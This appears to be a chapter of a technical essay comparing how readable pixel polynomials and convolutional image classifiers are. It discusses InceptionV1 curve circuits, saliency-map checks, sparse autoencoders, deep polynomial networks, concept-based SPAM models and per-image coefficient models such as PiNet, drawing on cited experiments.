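Anyone who has a convolutional network can inspect every weight and calculation, but most of the numbers have no stated meaning. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) splits reverse engineering into two steps, neither of them easy. The first is to understand every neuron correctly, and the second is to understand the weights that connect them. A neuron, or unit, is one of the numbers that a layer computes, though in a convolutional layer researchers usually count a filter and its whole grid of outputs as one unit. A pixel polynomial seems to make the first step unnecessary because every term has a name from the start.

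### Expanding a network into monomials

A network whose layers all square their weighted sums is a polynomial in the pixels, so it has named terms too. After three layers, the polynomial has degree 8.

The four-term model ad + bc − ab − cd is already such a network when written as two squared patterns. One filter compares the diagonals, the other compares the rows, and the score is a weighted sum of their squared outputs. Now add a second layer that squares this score:

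(ad + bc − ab − cd)² = (a − c)²·(d − b)².

When pixels are only on or off, the new unit outputs 1 if exactly one pixel is on in each column, and 0 otherwise. That is a simple rule, but the list of monomials is

a²b² + a²d² + b²c² + c²d² − 2a²bd − 2ab²c − 2acd² − 2bc²d + 4abcd.

Every coefficient has a name, but a reader would need to do some work to find the rule in them. A third squaring layer would produce 25 monomials of degree 8 without changing the answer for any picture whose pixels are each on or off.

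An image of 784 pixels has about 3.7 × 10^18 monomials up to degree 8. Small filters rule out most of them. If all three layers use 3 by 3 filters, each output of the third layer depends on a 7 by 7 pixel patch, and about 380 billion monomials fit into such a patch somewhere in the image. With 32 filters per layer, the three layers have only 18,816 weights, including constants. Together with the weights of the final sum, these determine all the monomials' coefficients, so the coefficients can't vary independently.

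The two kinds of model therefore differ in how many terms they contain and how compactly those terms are written. Expanding a deep network names every coefficient but can make the model harder to understand, as with the Tsetlin clause that would expand to a quadrillion monomials.

### Training method and architecture

Pearce and colleagues trained their bilinear digit classifier with gradient descent, and its scores are still exact sums of pixel products, so gradient descent alone does not make a network hard to read.

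Fitting a pixel polynomial by least squares cannot get stuck in a misleading local minimum, but training a network can. The two-filter network for the four-pixel task gets stuck if every filter weight starts at −1. Each training picture has two pixels on, so each filter's sum is −2, and subtracting 1 gives −3, which the next step replaces with zero. Small changes to the filter weights leave both outputs at zero, so gradient descent can adjust only the constant in the final sum. With targets of 1 for diagonals and 0 for rows, the network's output settles at ½ for every picture. Other weights would fit every target exactly, but training never reaches them from this start. Larger networks with random starting weights are unlikely to have all their units stuck at zero, but some units can be.

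Even a perfect network does not have unique weights, so no amount of data could identify them. Swapping the two filters, together with the weights on their outputs, gives the same score for every image. A layer of 32 filters can be ordered in about 2.6 × 10^35 ways. If the nonlinear function replaces negative numbers with zero, doubling a filter's weights and constant while halving the weights on its output also leaves every score unchanged.

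The order of the filters matters less when studying a single trained network than when comparing two. In the four-pixel network, one filter still responds to a and d wherever it appears in the list. But unit 12 in one training run need not correspond to unit 12 in the next, whereas x3·x4 always refers to the same two pixels. The architecture is a larger obstacle to interpretation because it feeds mixtures of mixtures into each later layer.

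### An exact formula for each image

*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) derives an exact description of networks that replace negative numbers with zero, even though these networks are not polynomials. For a given image, each unit either passes on its weighted sum or outputs zero. Once these on-off states are known, every layer is an ordinary weighted sum, and multiplying the layers together gives one coefficient per pixel plus a constant. The paper's method, OpenBox, computes this formula and the conditions under which it holds.

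The earlier network with h1 = max(0, a + d − 1) and h2 = max(0, b + c − 1) has four formulas:

| Outputs above zero | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Only h1 | a + d − 1 |
| Only h2 | b + c − 1 |
| Both | a + b + c + d − 2 |

For an image with a = 0.9, b = 0.2, c = 0.1 and d = 0.8, only h1 is above zero, so the score is 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. The score is a + d − 1 for every image with a + d > 1 and b + c ≤ 1.

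Chu and colleagues call a model interpretable if it explicitly provides the features that define its decisions. By that definition, a network is interpretable once someone has computed its formulas. But 100 hidden units have up to 2^100 on-off patterns, about 10^30, so nobody could read a complete list of the formulas. A pixel polynomial uses one long formula for all images, while a network of this kind uses a short formula for each region, and there may be an enormous number of regions.

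*Neural Ideals and Neural Codes* (Yerrapati, Dixit and Shukla, 2026) writes the on-off patterns as polynomials, using products such as "unit 3 is on and unit 4 is off" to describe which patterns occur for a class. The factors are units instead of pixels, so a reader still has to find out what each unit responds to.

In large networks, even the formula for one image can be disappointing. Navarrete Michelini, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *A Tour of Convolutional Networks Guided by Linear Interpreters*, froze the on-off states of six well-known classifiers and separated each score into a sum over pixels and a constant. They had considered it plausible that the pixel weights would form a template resembling the image, but they found no such template. On average over 100 photographs, the constant made up most of the score:

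| Network | Share of the score from the constant |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 81.1% |
| SqueezeNet 1.1 | 84.3% |
| VGG-19 | 85.5% |
| Inception v3 | 91.6% |
| DenseNet-161 | 95.0% |

A constant is a single number per class, so it cannot show which part of the image mattered. It still depends on the image, because the image determines which units are on and therefore which of the network's internal constants reach the output. The split between the constant and the pixel terms also depends on which brightness counts as zero, as it does for a polynomial. Storing the four-pixel image as a negative turns a + d − 1 into 1 − a − d, which changes the constant from −1 to 1 without changing the score.

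### Saliency maps

A saliency map colours each pixel by its importance for one prediction. The simplest version uses the gradient, which measures how fast the class score changes when a pixel gets slightly brighter. In a network that replaces negative numbers with zero, the gradient is the list of pixel coefficients in the local formula. For the image above, the gradient is 1 for a and d and 0 for b and c, which correctly shows the bright diagonal.

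The map can change abruptly. If a + d falls from 1.02 to 0.98, the score drops by only 0.02, but the map goes from two highlighted pixels to none. The polynomial ad + bc avoids this because its gradient for pixel a is the brightness of d, which changes gradually. Large networks can be manipulated in a similar way. Chu and colleagues cite work by Ghorbani in which two images that looked the same and received the same prediction had very different explanations.

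Researchers have modified the gradient in many ways to make cleaner saliency maps, but those maps may no longer depend on the network. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues proposed testing this by replacing the trained weights with random ones and drawing the map again. A map that hardly changes can't be showing what the network learned. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) reports that many saliency methods failed simple checks of this kind. Their maps can still look convincing if they trace the object's outline, where people expect the evidence to be.

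The coefficients of a pixel polynomial pass this check automatically, because replacing them with random numbers replaces the explanation too. But passing is only weak evidence that an explanation can be trusted. A suppressor's coefficient also changes when someone randomises the model, and it can still mislead a reader about how coats differ from shirts.

### Images made to activate a unit

Feature visualisation describes a unit instead of a single prediction. The researcher starts with random noise, calculates how each pixel affects the unit's output, changes the pixels slightly to raise that output, and repeats. If the final image contains feathers, the unit may respond to feathers. Berkes and Wiskott calculate the input that gives a quadratic function its highest score for the same purpose. Both methods can produce unrealistic images.

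Geirhos and colleagues tested whether these visualisations show how a network handles ordinary photographs. If they do, a visualisation for "cat" should activate many of the same units as photographs of cats. The researchers compared visualisations layer by layer with photographs of the same class and of other classes, and found that networks process visualisations largely along different paths from photographs. They also proved that visualisations are guaranteed to be reliable only if one already knows a lot about the network. They still consider visualisations useful for studying units, but an image that activates a unit very strongly is weak evidence of how that unit responds to ordinary photographs.

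Researchers can show people real photographs instead. In an experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, people saw images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it strongly. For units in the convolutional network ResNet-50, they chose correctly 83% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found that part of this success did not come from understanding the unit. They replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which carry little information about the unit. The 62 people who took this version for ResNet-50 were still right in 60.0% of 2,480 trials, probably because they could rule out an answer that resembled the weakly activating images. Accuracy was 23 percentage points higher with the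 strongly activating images, so those images did help people predict what a unit in a convolutional network responds to.

### Circuits in InceptionV1

The most detailed attempt to interpret a convolutional network concerns InceptionV1, a 2014 classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. It has around 10,000 different neurons, according to Distill, the online journal that published much of the work. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied groups of these neurons together with the weights between them, which they call circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that circuits are meant to show how the network combines neurons, which descriptions of individual neurons leave out.

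Their main example is a family of units that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each in a different orientation. They offer seven kinds of evidence:

| Test | Result for the curve units |
|---|---|
| Generate an image that activates the unit | The image contains curves |
| Collect photographs that activate it | Strong responses come from curves in the expected orientation |
| Draw artificial shapes | Curves near that orientation activate it; straight lines and sharp corners do not activate it strongly |
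| Rotate the photographs | The response fades and the unit for the next orientation takes over |
| Read the incoming weights | They form a procedure for detecting curves |
| Find the later units that use it | These respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces |
| Set all the weights by hand | The handmade units behave much like the originals |

A person can read learned weights deep inside a network once the units they connect have names. For example, a 5 by 5 grid of weights connects an earlier, simpler curve unit to a later one. When the two units have the same orientation, the large positive weights in the grid lie along a curve, so the later unit responds when the earlier one detects short pieces of curve in the right places. When the orientations are opposite, the weights there are negative. Olah and colleagues concede that they don't know the role of many smaller weights.

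In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) examined ten of these units more closely. For one unit, an author sorted more than 800 images into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves with a different orientation, without seeing how strongly each image activated the unit. Strong responses matched the curve labels well. But the unit responds in 11% of cases, usually weakly, and many weak responses came from images labelled as something else. When the researchers weighted each case by the strength of the response, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. They attribute the rest partly to subtle curves that the labeller missed and partly to misfires.

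Artificial curves produced responses up to 24 standard deviations above the average. Changing the colour or brightness made little difference, but a barely visible change in orientation or radius could move the response by several standard deviations. "It detects curves" is therefore a good summary of the unit's function but doesn't reliably predict its exact output. The researchers had expected to spend a week on the family but spent months. They argue that a unit's basic function is usually clear at a glance, and that most of the time went into details.

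*Curve Circuits* (2021) provides the strongest evidence of understanding, because it rebuilds a curve-detecting circuit from scratch. The handmade units approximated the originals across a range of radii and orientations. The reconstruction has about 50,000 weights, which would be impossible to set one at a time without a general rule. It worked because the same few patterns recur in rotated form. The artificial version handled colours and textures less well than the original.

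Other circuits involve whole objects. Over several layers, InceptionV1 has separate units for left-facing and right-facing dog heads. The two groups suppress each other, and later units respond to a head facing either way. Another unit responds to cars, with positive weights for windows in the upper part of its patch and wheels in the lower part.

Only some of the network's units are readable. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If two neurons each have five unrelated meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. In the layer after the car unit, the network spreads its information about cars over several neurons that respond mainly to dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suspect that it lets the network represent more things than it has neurons.

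Later researchers have looked for smaller networks inside the full one. Andrade (2025) removed connections from a convolutional network until only those needed for one category remained. On 30 new images per category, the reduced networks kept 90.9% of the original accuracy (47.5% compared with 52.3%). *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* reports that the overlap between such reduced networks varied from less than 1% to more than 99%. Removing connections leaves less of the network to study, but it doesn't explain what the remaining connections mean.

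Much of this research has moved to other kinds of model. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) describes work on circuits in vision as limited compared with work on language models. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) finds circuits that recognise particular classes in vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information from all of them. The researchers also used these circuits to change the model's behaviour.

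### Separating mixed neurons with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is an extra network designed to undo superposition. It takes the outputs of a layer and rewrites them as a sum of a few patterns from a long learned list. Each pattern, called a feature, may involve many neurons, but researchers hope it has only one meaning. Training balances reproducing the layer's outputs accurately against using few features at a time.

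Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied the method to five early layers of the same network, using two to eight times as many features as neurons. Several of the new features detect curves at orientations that the curve neurons missed. One neuron that earlier researchers could not classify combines features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and more complex stripes.

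Another neuron responded to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it into a feature for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. When Gorton penalised the use of features more heavily, the third became weaker and the other two stronger. The strength of the penalty therefore affects which features a researcher finds, much as λ affects which products the lasso keeps. Gorton presents the work as a very early report based on examples. A follow-up, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025), says that understanding the network as a whole needs more work and suggests automating the interpretation.

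Researchers disagree about how well sparse autoencoders work on newer vision models. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports valid and interpretable features in image encoders, image generators and models that combine images with text. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) points out that testing what a feature means in images is harder than measuring properties such as how few features are active.

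*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision transformer and image collection. A language model read captions of image patches, guessed what a feature represented, and used its guess to predict the feature's strength on other patches. The autoencoders reproduced 89% to 99% of the variation in the transformers' outputs, but the average correlation between predicted and true strengths was only 0.02 to 0.43. Vague captions could explain some of the low correlations. In a small survey, people reached correlations of 0.51 for a feature they described as "branches" and 0.63 for one they described as "water". Most of the usual measures of interpretability were at best moderately correlated with each other.

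Colin and colleagues ran a much larger experiment with people. They chose features that mattered for a model's predictions and showed participants images that activated each one, with the relevant areas marked. Participants then either clicked where the feature would appear in a new image or described it in words. The analysis covered 377 people, about 13,400 responses and six vision transformers.

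Median click scores ranged from 71 for DINOv2, a model trained without labels, to 86 for an ordinary supervised transformer, where random clicking would score 50. People could therefore locate many features, but they were most confident in their descriptions for DINOv2, which had the lowest click score. Features confined to a small area were easier to understand, although this comparison rests on only six models. Accuracy on standard tasks did not predict interpretability. These figures show what the method can achieve in vision, but they do not measure how readable a convolutional classifier of digits or clothes would be, because none of the six models was a convolutional network.

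### The checklist applied to a network

Neither model does well on the first question of the checklist, whether a person can reproduce the output by hand, because either calculation would take weeks. LeNet-5 needs about 400,000 multiplications and about as many additions per digit, slightly more than the hypothetical polynomial with 30,000 terms needs.

The parts of a convolutional network can be more meaningful than those of a large pixel polynomial. If we mark where a unit that detects dog heads responds most strongly in each of fifty photographs, the marks should follow the heads around the frame, whereas a pixel product always uses the same pixels, whatever appears there. Only some units have this advantage, and the evidence comes from a network trained on a large and varied set of photographs. A small network trained on MNIST may not have equally recognisable units, so its builder would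 have to run this test on it.

The weights are not unique, because units can be reordered and rescaled without changing the network's output, but similar units may still appear each time someone trains a network. Olah and colleagues found curve units in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a version of ResNet, though they call this evidence anecdotal. Pearce and colleagues have firmer evidence for their bilinear models because they measured how similar the leading patterns were between training runs.

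In experiments, people have predicted how parts of a convolutional network respond to new images, but there is no such evidence for the pixel polynomial. Participants in the ResNet-50 experiment predicted which images would activate a unit, and the curve researchers predicted responses to shapes they had drawn. These predictions are only about parts of a network, however, and knowing that a unit responds to curves does not tell us whether the network will call a particular garment a coat or a shirt.

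Inspecting units has also helped people find a real weakness. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI studied a convolutional version of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and found units that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. They then taped paper with the word "iPod" to an apple, and the model classified the apple as an iPod. More descriptive captions made such mistakes less common, so part of the error came from the wording of the possible answers. The planted-error test from the checklist would allow a fairer comparison with a pixel polynomial.

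## Models between pixel polynomials and deep networks

Some models keep part of what makes a pixel polynomial readable and part of what makes a deep network accurate. A designer can approximate a trained network with a polynomial, build a deep network from stacked multiplications, apply a polynomial to named parts such as wings and beaks, or use a network to generate a new formula for each image. These approaches differ in which quantities have names and which remain inside a network.

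### Imitating a trained network

In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) approximate a trained network with one hidden layer by finding the polynomial with the smallest average squared difference from its output. They assume that the inputs follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution so that they can calculate the necessary averages from the network's weights with a formula, instead of running the network on many images and fitting a regression to the results.

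For units that replace negative numbers with zero, the linear version multiplies each unit's incoming weights by the share of inputs for which the unit is above zero. A unit that is above zero for 30% of inputs is therefore replaced by 30% of its weighted sum, plus a constant that makes the averages match. The quadratic version adds a squared term to approximate the bend in the unit's response. If the unit's sum u has mean 0 and variance 1, the best quadratic is about 0.2 + 0.5·u + 0.2·u². It accounts for 97% of the variance in the unit's output, compared with 73% for the best straight line.

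We can apply this to the two-filter network for the four-pixel task, whose score is max(0, a + d − 1) + max(0, b + c − 1). Suppose each pixel varied independently and normally around ½ with a variance of ½. The best quadratic imitation would be roughly

0.4·(ad + bc) + 0.2·(a² + b² + c² + d²) + 0.1·(a + b + c + d) − 0.2.

The only products of different pixels with nonzero coefficients are the two diagonal pairs, so a reader can see what the network detects. But the polynomial that imitates the network outputs 0.8 for the diagonals and 0.4 for the rows, while the network outputs 1 and 0. The mismatch arises because the polynomial is fitted to normally distributed inputs, and pixels that are only on or off are far from normally distributed.

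For MNIST, Belrose and Rigg used a mixture of ten normal distributions, one per digit, with the same averages and covariances as the real images. Solving for the quadratic exactly would have required the same enormous table that prevented Emschwiller and colleagues from fitting every product, so Belrose and Rigg first calculated the coefficients as if the pixels were independent. They then refined them by gradient descent on artificial digits drawn from the mixture. The resulting quadratic explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs on such digits.

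The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a quadratic already explains 97% for a single unit whose sum is centred on zero, whatever the unit has learned. The unexplained 5% can also determine the predicted class when two classes have similar scores.

After 500 to 1,000 training steps, the linear approximation began to get much worse, and it kept worsening until about step 4,000, while the quadratic one stayed about as good. Belrose and Rigg conclude that the network was learning to use relationships between pairs of pixels. The most important patterns in the quadratic, found with the eigenvector method described earlier, looked most like digits between about steps 4,000 and 16,000. After that, the network began to overfit and the patterns became less clear.

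The researchers also tested whether the approximation captures something the network relies on. They rewrote the linear coefficients for the ten digits as ten orthogonal patterns, then removed from every test image the part that matched the leading patterns. Removing four patterns lowered the network's accuracy to below 50%, and removing all ten lowered it to chance, although people could still read the digits.

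The network depends on these ten directions out of 784. But a direction can be necessary without helping to distinguish the classes, as the four-pixel network shows. Under the assumptions above, each of its units is on half of the time, so its linear approximation is half the total brightness plus a constant. That formula can't separate diagonals from rows, because all four pictures are equally bright. Yet the network fails when the brightness pattern is removed, because neither unit then rises above zero for any of the four pictures. For example, the diagonal with a and d on becomes a = d = ½ and b = c = −½.

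This approach doesn't reduce accuracy, because the original network still classifies the images. But the named coefficients belong to an approximation of that network, which is open to Rudin's objection that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. Belrose and Rigg consider degree 2 the practical limit for networks with tens of thousands of internal values, and say that their method is of little use by itself if the best quadratic fits poorly. They derived the method for networks with a single hidden layer. One could approximate each layer of a deep convolutional network separately, but the products in later layers would be products of units instead of pixels.

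### Products within patches

A builder who wants the formula itself to make the decision can restrict which pixels it multiplies. Aldana-Bobadilla, Molina-Villegas and colleagues (2026), in *Polynomial Perceptrons for Compact, Robust, and Interpretable Machine Learning Models*, divide a 28-by-28 image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. A separate polynomial of degree 2 turns each patch into one number, and each class score is a weighted sum of these numbers. Aldana-Bobadilla and colleagues report the following results on Fashion-MNIST:

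| Model | Weights | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial with all products in the image | 3,085,050 | 88.9% |
| Four separate patches | 78,062 | 92.7% |
| Nine overlapping patches | 175,627 | 94.1% |
| Small convolutional network | 50,186 | 90.4% |
| Larger convolutional network | 230,218 | 92.0% |

Multiplying out any model with patches gives a pixel polynomial of degree 2. The polynomial with all products could therefore represent the same function, so its lower accuracy must come from the fitting. With 308,505 coefficients per class and 60,000 training images, it can easily overfit.

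The 94.1% is surprisingly high, because the best classifier with a polynomial kernel in the benchmark by Xiao and colleagues reached only 89.1%, and the model with patches has to sort ten kinds of clothing using only nine numbers per image. The researchers say they repeated each experiment with "N" random starting points but never give the value of N. Other researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on this advantage over convolutional networks.

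Every pixel product is still named, and the nine patch numbers add a useful intermediate level. Multiplying a patch's number by its weight for "ankle boot" gives that patch's exact contribution to the score. The researchers colour one boot image by these contributions, though with 4-by-4 patches, which they did not use in the accuracy tests. If the patches do not overlap, each patch has the same polynomial for all ten classes, apart from one multiplier per class, so a product's coefficient for "coat" can't be adjusted without changing either its coefficients for other classes or the patch's other coefficients for "coat".

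Their method of summarising a whole class can be misleading. It splits each coefficient among the pixels in the product and adds up the shares for each pixel. In the four-term model ad + bc − ab − cd, pixel a receives ½ from ad and −½ from ab, for a total of 0. The other three pixels also get 0, although these four pixels alone determine the score.

Aldana-Bobadilla and colleagues acknowledge that the interpretability comes from the inputs, not the classifier. They also applied their model to text converted into lists of numbers with no individual meanings. They could not interpret the resulting coefficients, so they removed words one at a time to see how the prediction changed.

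### Deep networks made of products

Polynomials of much higher degree are practical if nobody has to list their terms. Chrysos, Georgopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Augmenting Deep Classifiers with Polynomial Neural Networks*, begin with a full polynomial, which has a separate coefficient for every product, and replace each degree's coefficients with a factorised form. For degree 2 it is

(C1·z) ∗ (C2·z),

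where z is the list of inputs, C1 and C2 are tables of weights, and ∗ multiplies the two lists of weighted sums entry by entry, as in a bilinear layer. For an image of 784 pixels, each entry uses 1,568 weights, which determine the coefficients of 307,720 squares and products. A degree-3 term multiplies three lists, and so on.

An earlier design, the Π-net, saves more weights by building each degree from the previous one:

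x(n) = (A(n)·z) ∗ (S(n)·x(n−1) + b(n)) + x(n−1).

Here x(n) is the result after step n, A(n) and S(n) are tables of weights, and b(n) is a list of constants. Each step multiplies the previous result by new weighted sums of the input, which raises the degree by one. It then adds the previous result to keep the lower-degree terms. Terms of several degrees share the same weights. Chrysos and colleagues point out that this sharing makes the network smaller but less expressive. If the output of one such block becomes the input of the next, their degrees multiply, so eight blocks of degree 2 give degree 2^8 = 256.

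Chrysos, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization of polynomial networks for image recognition*, improved the training of these networks and compared them with ResNet18, a standard 18-layer convolutional network, on sets of colour photographs:

| Photographs | Π-net | Improved version | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.7% | 94.5% | 94.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.7% | 76.9% | 76.0% |
| STL-10 | 56.3% | 82.8% | 74.1% |
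| Tiny ImageNet | 50.2% | 61.5% | 61.5% |
| ImageNet | 65.3% | 70.2% | 69.8% |

The improvement came from smaller starting weights, rescaling inside the network and several measures against overfitting. The comparison somewhat favours the polynomials, because the researchers did not apply the same measures against overfitting to ResNet18. The improved networks are also not strictly polynomials, because they divide some internal values by a measure of how much those values vary within the image, and at several points they keep only the largest of a group of neighbouring values.

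*Multilinear Operator Networks* (Cheng, Chrysos and colleagues, 2024) describes MONet, a network whose layers only add and multiply, and reports that it performs about as well as modern networks. *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition* (Wang, Gregory and Chrysos, 2026) lists the 33-million-weight version of MONet at 81.3% accuracy on ImageNet and presents networks that are more accurate. The largest convolutional version of these newer networks reaches 84.9%, compared with 84.5% for a conventional network of the same size.

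These networks still divide by the spread of their internal values. When Wang and colleagues replaced that step with a fixed rescaling, so that classifying an image involved only addition and multiplication, the accuracy of a 26-million-weight network fell from 83.9% to 82.7%. A similar conventional network reaches 83.0%. These results depend on multiplication, since replacing the products with sums in a small version lowered accuracy by 22.3 percentage points.

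A strict polynomial can therefore classify photographs nearly as well as a conventional network of similar size, but only at a degree far too high for anyone to read its terms. At degree 256, the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image allow more than 10^390 monomials. The network stores far fewer weights than this, but they are no easier to read than those of other deep networks. Wang and colleagues, who do not present readability as the purpose, remove other nonlinear functions partly to make it easier to run networks on encrypted data, where addition and multiplication are the convenient operations.

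Researchers disagree about whether polynomial networks are interpretable. Chrysos and colleagues credit polynomial networks in general with improved interpretability and cite Dubey and colleagues as support. But Dubey and colleagues call the earlier polynomial networks by Chrysos's group non-interpretable, because those networks learn high-degree polynomials directly from inputs such as raw images. Dubey and colleagues' own results come from low-degree polynomials of named inputs, so they do not support the broader claim.

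It is also unclear in general whether a deep polynomial network's function determines its weights. *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues, 2025) describes this property, called identifiability, as key to interpretability but poorly understood. The paper proves that it usually holds, under mild conditions, if no layer is wider than the one before it. For networks that narrow and then widen again, it holds if the later layers do not widen too quickly relative to the units' degree. As in other networks, the units can still be reordered and rescaled without changing the function, and the weights alone do not show what a unit responds to.

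### Polynomials of named concepts

A short polynomial is much easier to read if its inputs are things like "yellow wing" instead of pixel brightness. Dubey and colleagues follow this approach in SPAM (Scalable Polynomial Additive Models). For images, they first train ResNet-50, a convolutional network, to detect such concepts, and then use a polynomial to combine its outputs into class scores. For degree 2 the score is

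b + u·x + λ1·(u1·s)² + λ2·(u2·s)² + …,

where x lists the detected concepts and s contains their square roots. Each squared match works like the patterns of an interaction matrix, except that training finds the patterns directly. Multiplying out the squares gives one coefficient for every pair of concepts. The square roots keep products on the same scale as single concepts. For example, two concepts with strengths 0.5 and 0.6 contribute about 0.55 as a pair instead of 0.30. All classes share the patterns u1, u2 and so on, but each class has its own values of λ.

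Dubey and colleagues tested this on photographs of 200 bird species with 278 concepts, such as beak shape and wing colour, and on a larger collection with 1,486 classes of birds. They also used a private collection of household objects with 2,618 concepts, where the model had to locate objects as well as name them. The last column of the table gives the score for that task, from 0 to 1.

| Model applied to the detected concepts | 200 bird species | 1,486 bird classes | Household objects |
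|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of single concepts | 74.51% | 39.32% | 0.192 |
| Polynomial with a free coefficient for every pair | 76.17% | 42.92% | 0.219 |
| SPAM, degree 2 | 77.86% | 46.05% | 0.236 |
| Neural network | 76.84% | 45.84% | 0.238 |

SPAM roughly matches a neural network given the same concepts, and it beats the polynomial that fits a separate weight for every pair. Having fewer weights probably helps, and the square roots may too. The table does not compare SPAM with a network that classifies the photographs directly, so it doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by reducing each photograph to a list of concepts.

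The formula for the 200 species is still long. The concepts form 38,503 possible pairs of different concepts, and Dubey and colleagues found that about 6% of the interactions were enough for competitive accuracy. That would leave around 2,300 pairs, so a reader has to rely on the largest contributions to each prediction.

The researchers tested whether such shortened explanations help people. Participants saw eight bird photographs with explanations, four for each of two species. They then saw only the explanations for five new photographs and guessed which of the two species the model had chosen for each. Each explanation listed the seven most important terms, which for SPAM included 3.1 pairs on average. Each experiment had 150 participants. The researchers kept only those who answered the first question correctly and calculated accuracy from the other four.

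People were right 71% of the time with SPAM, 67% with the weighted sum of single concepts and 65% with a neural network explained by LIME, a post-hoc method that fits a simple linear model around one prediction. Guessing would give 50%. SPAM's advantage over the weighted sum was small (p = 0.04 in a one-sided test). People were most accurate with seven terms and less accurate with longer explanations.

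This is direct evidence that an explanation can include products without becoming harder to use, at least when their factors have familiar names. It is only weak evidence on whether people could use an explanation with 307,720 pixel terms. People may also have matched the lists to those they had just seen without understanding the reasons for the choice.

The concept detector remains a black box. If it detects a yellow wing on a bird whose wing is grey, the polynomial correctly shows how that detection affected the score, but not why the detector made the mistake. The risk is greater for the larger bird collection, where Dubey and colleagues used the detector they had trained on the 200 species. That collection has no concept labels, so nobody could check the detector's output.

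A formula can also be easy to read but solve little of the problem. In the four-pixel task, a detector could output whether a and d are both on, and whether b and c are both on. The classifier would then only have to add the two outputs. Anyone could understand that sum, but the difficult part, combining the pixels in each pair, would happen in the detector.

### A new formula for every image

Another kind of model keeps the pixels as inputs but lets a network choose their coefficients separately for each image. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, call such models pseudo-linear. Their version, PiNet, computes

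score = k + m·(π1(x)·x1 + π2(x)·x2 + …),

where k and m are fixed numbers, x is the whole image, and π1(x) is the coefficient that the network assigns to pixel 1 for that image. The network examines the image, produces a map of coefficients and then multiplies the map by the pixels.

Unlike a saliency map, the coefficient map directly produces the score. The constant k is the same for every image, so it can't hold most of the evidence the way the image-dependent constants did in the networks that Navarrete Michelini and colleagues analyzed. But the coefficients still come from a network, and Lobet and Chiaromonte acknowledge that their design moves the black box from the features to the coefficients.

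A polynomial of degree 2 can also be written in this form. In ad + bc, we can give pixel a the coefficient d, pixel b the coefficient c, and the other two pixels coefficients of 0. For the picture with a and d on, the map then highlights only a. If we instead split each product equally, giving pixel a the coefficient d/2, pixel d the coefficient a/2, and so on, the map highlights both a and d. Both versions give every image the same score, so an exact formula does not determine which pixels to credit for it.

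Any classifier can be written this way if every pixel's coefficient is the classifier's score divided by the total brightness of the image. The formula gives exactly the classifier's score for any image that is not completely black, but it does not explain how the classifier reached that score.

A real network can learn something similarly uninformative. Lobet and Chiaromonte trained PiNets to detect whether a triangle was present in artificial images of squares, circles and triangles. They knew which pixels belonged to triangles, so they could check whether the networks' maps highlighted them. One version produced its maps with a simple final stage that ignored how pixels are arranged. It classified the images accurately, but its maps located the triangles hardly better than chance. Versions that built their maps through a series of convolutional layers highlighted the triangles much more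 accurately.

The researchers compared the PiNets' maps with those from Grad-CAM, a widely used post-hoc method. The better PiNets did well without any adjustment of the brightness cutoff. When the researchers chose the best cutoff for each method, PiNets matched Grad-CAM only with extra measures, such as averaging several models or training the network to give the same map when it sees only the highlighted pixels. Showing the network the correct maps for 25 images, 3% of the training set, also helped substantially. Training took about twice as long as for an ordinary network.

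The other experiment used satellite images of floods. A PiNet learned only from the number of flooded pixels in each image, while a comparison network learned from maps that people had drawn. The overlap between the predicted and actual water, divided by the area covered by either, was 0.26 for the PiNet and 0.33 for the comparison network. The PiNet had therefore learned a fair amount about where the water was, although its training labels didn't give locations. Its average error in the number of water pixels was much smaller (1,110 compared with 2,582), but only the PiNet had trained on that number. Neither experiment gives an accuracy that we can compare with the results on digits, clothes or photographs in this section.

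Lobet and Chiaromonte criticise earlier pseudo-linear networks that also learned their own concepts, because both the concepts and the coefficients then came from black boxes. Using pixels avoids unclear concept labels but brings back the problem that a pixel identifies only a location in the image.

We also can't use a PiNet's map to predict what would happen if the image changed. With a pixel polynomial, anyone who has the coefficients can calculate the effect of brightening a pixel in any picture. If a PiNet gives pixel a the coefficient 0.9, brightening that pixel may change the coefficients of all the other pixels too, and we can only find out by running the network again.
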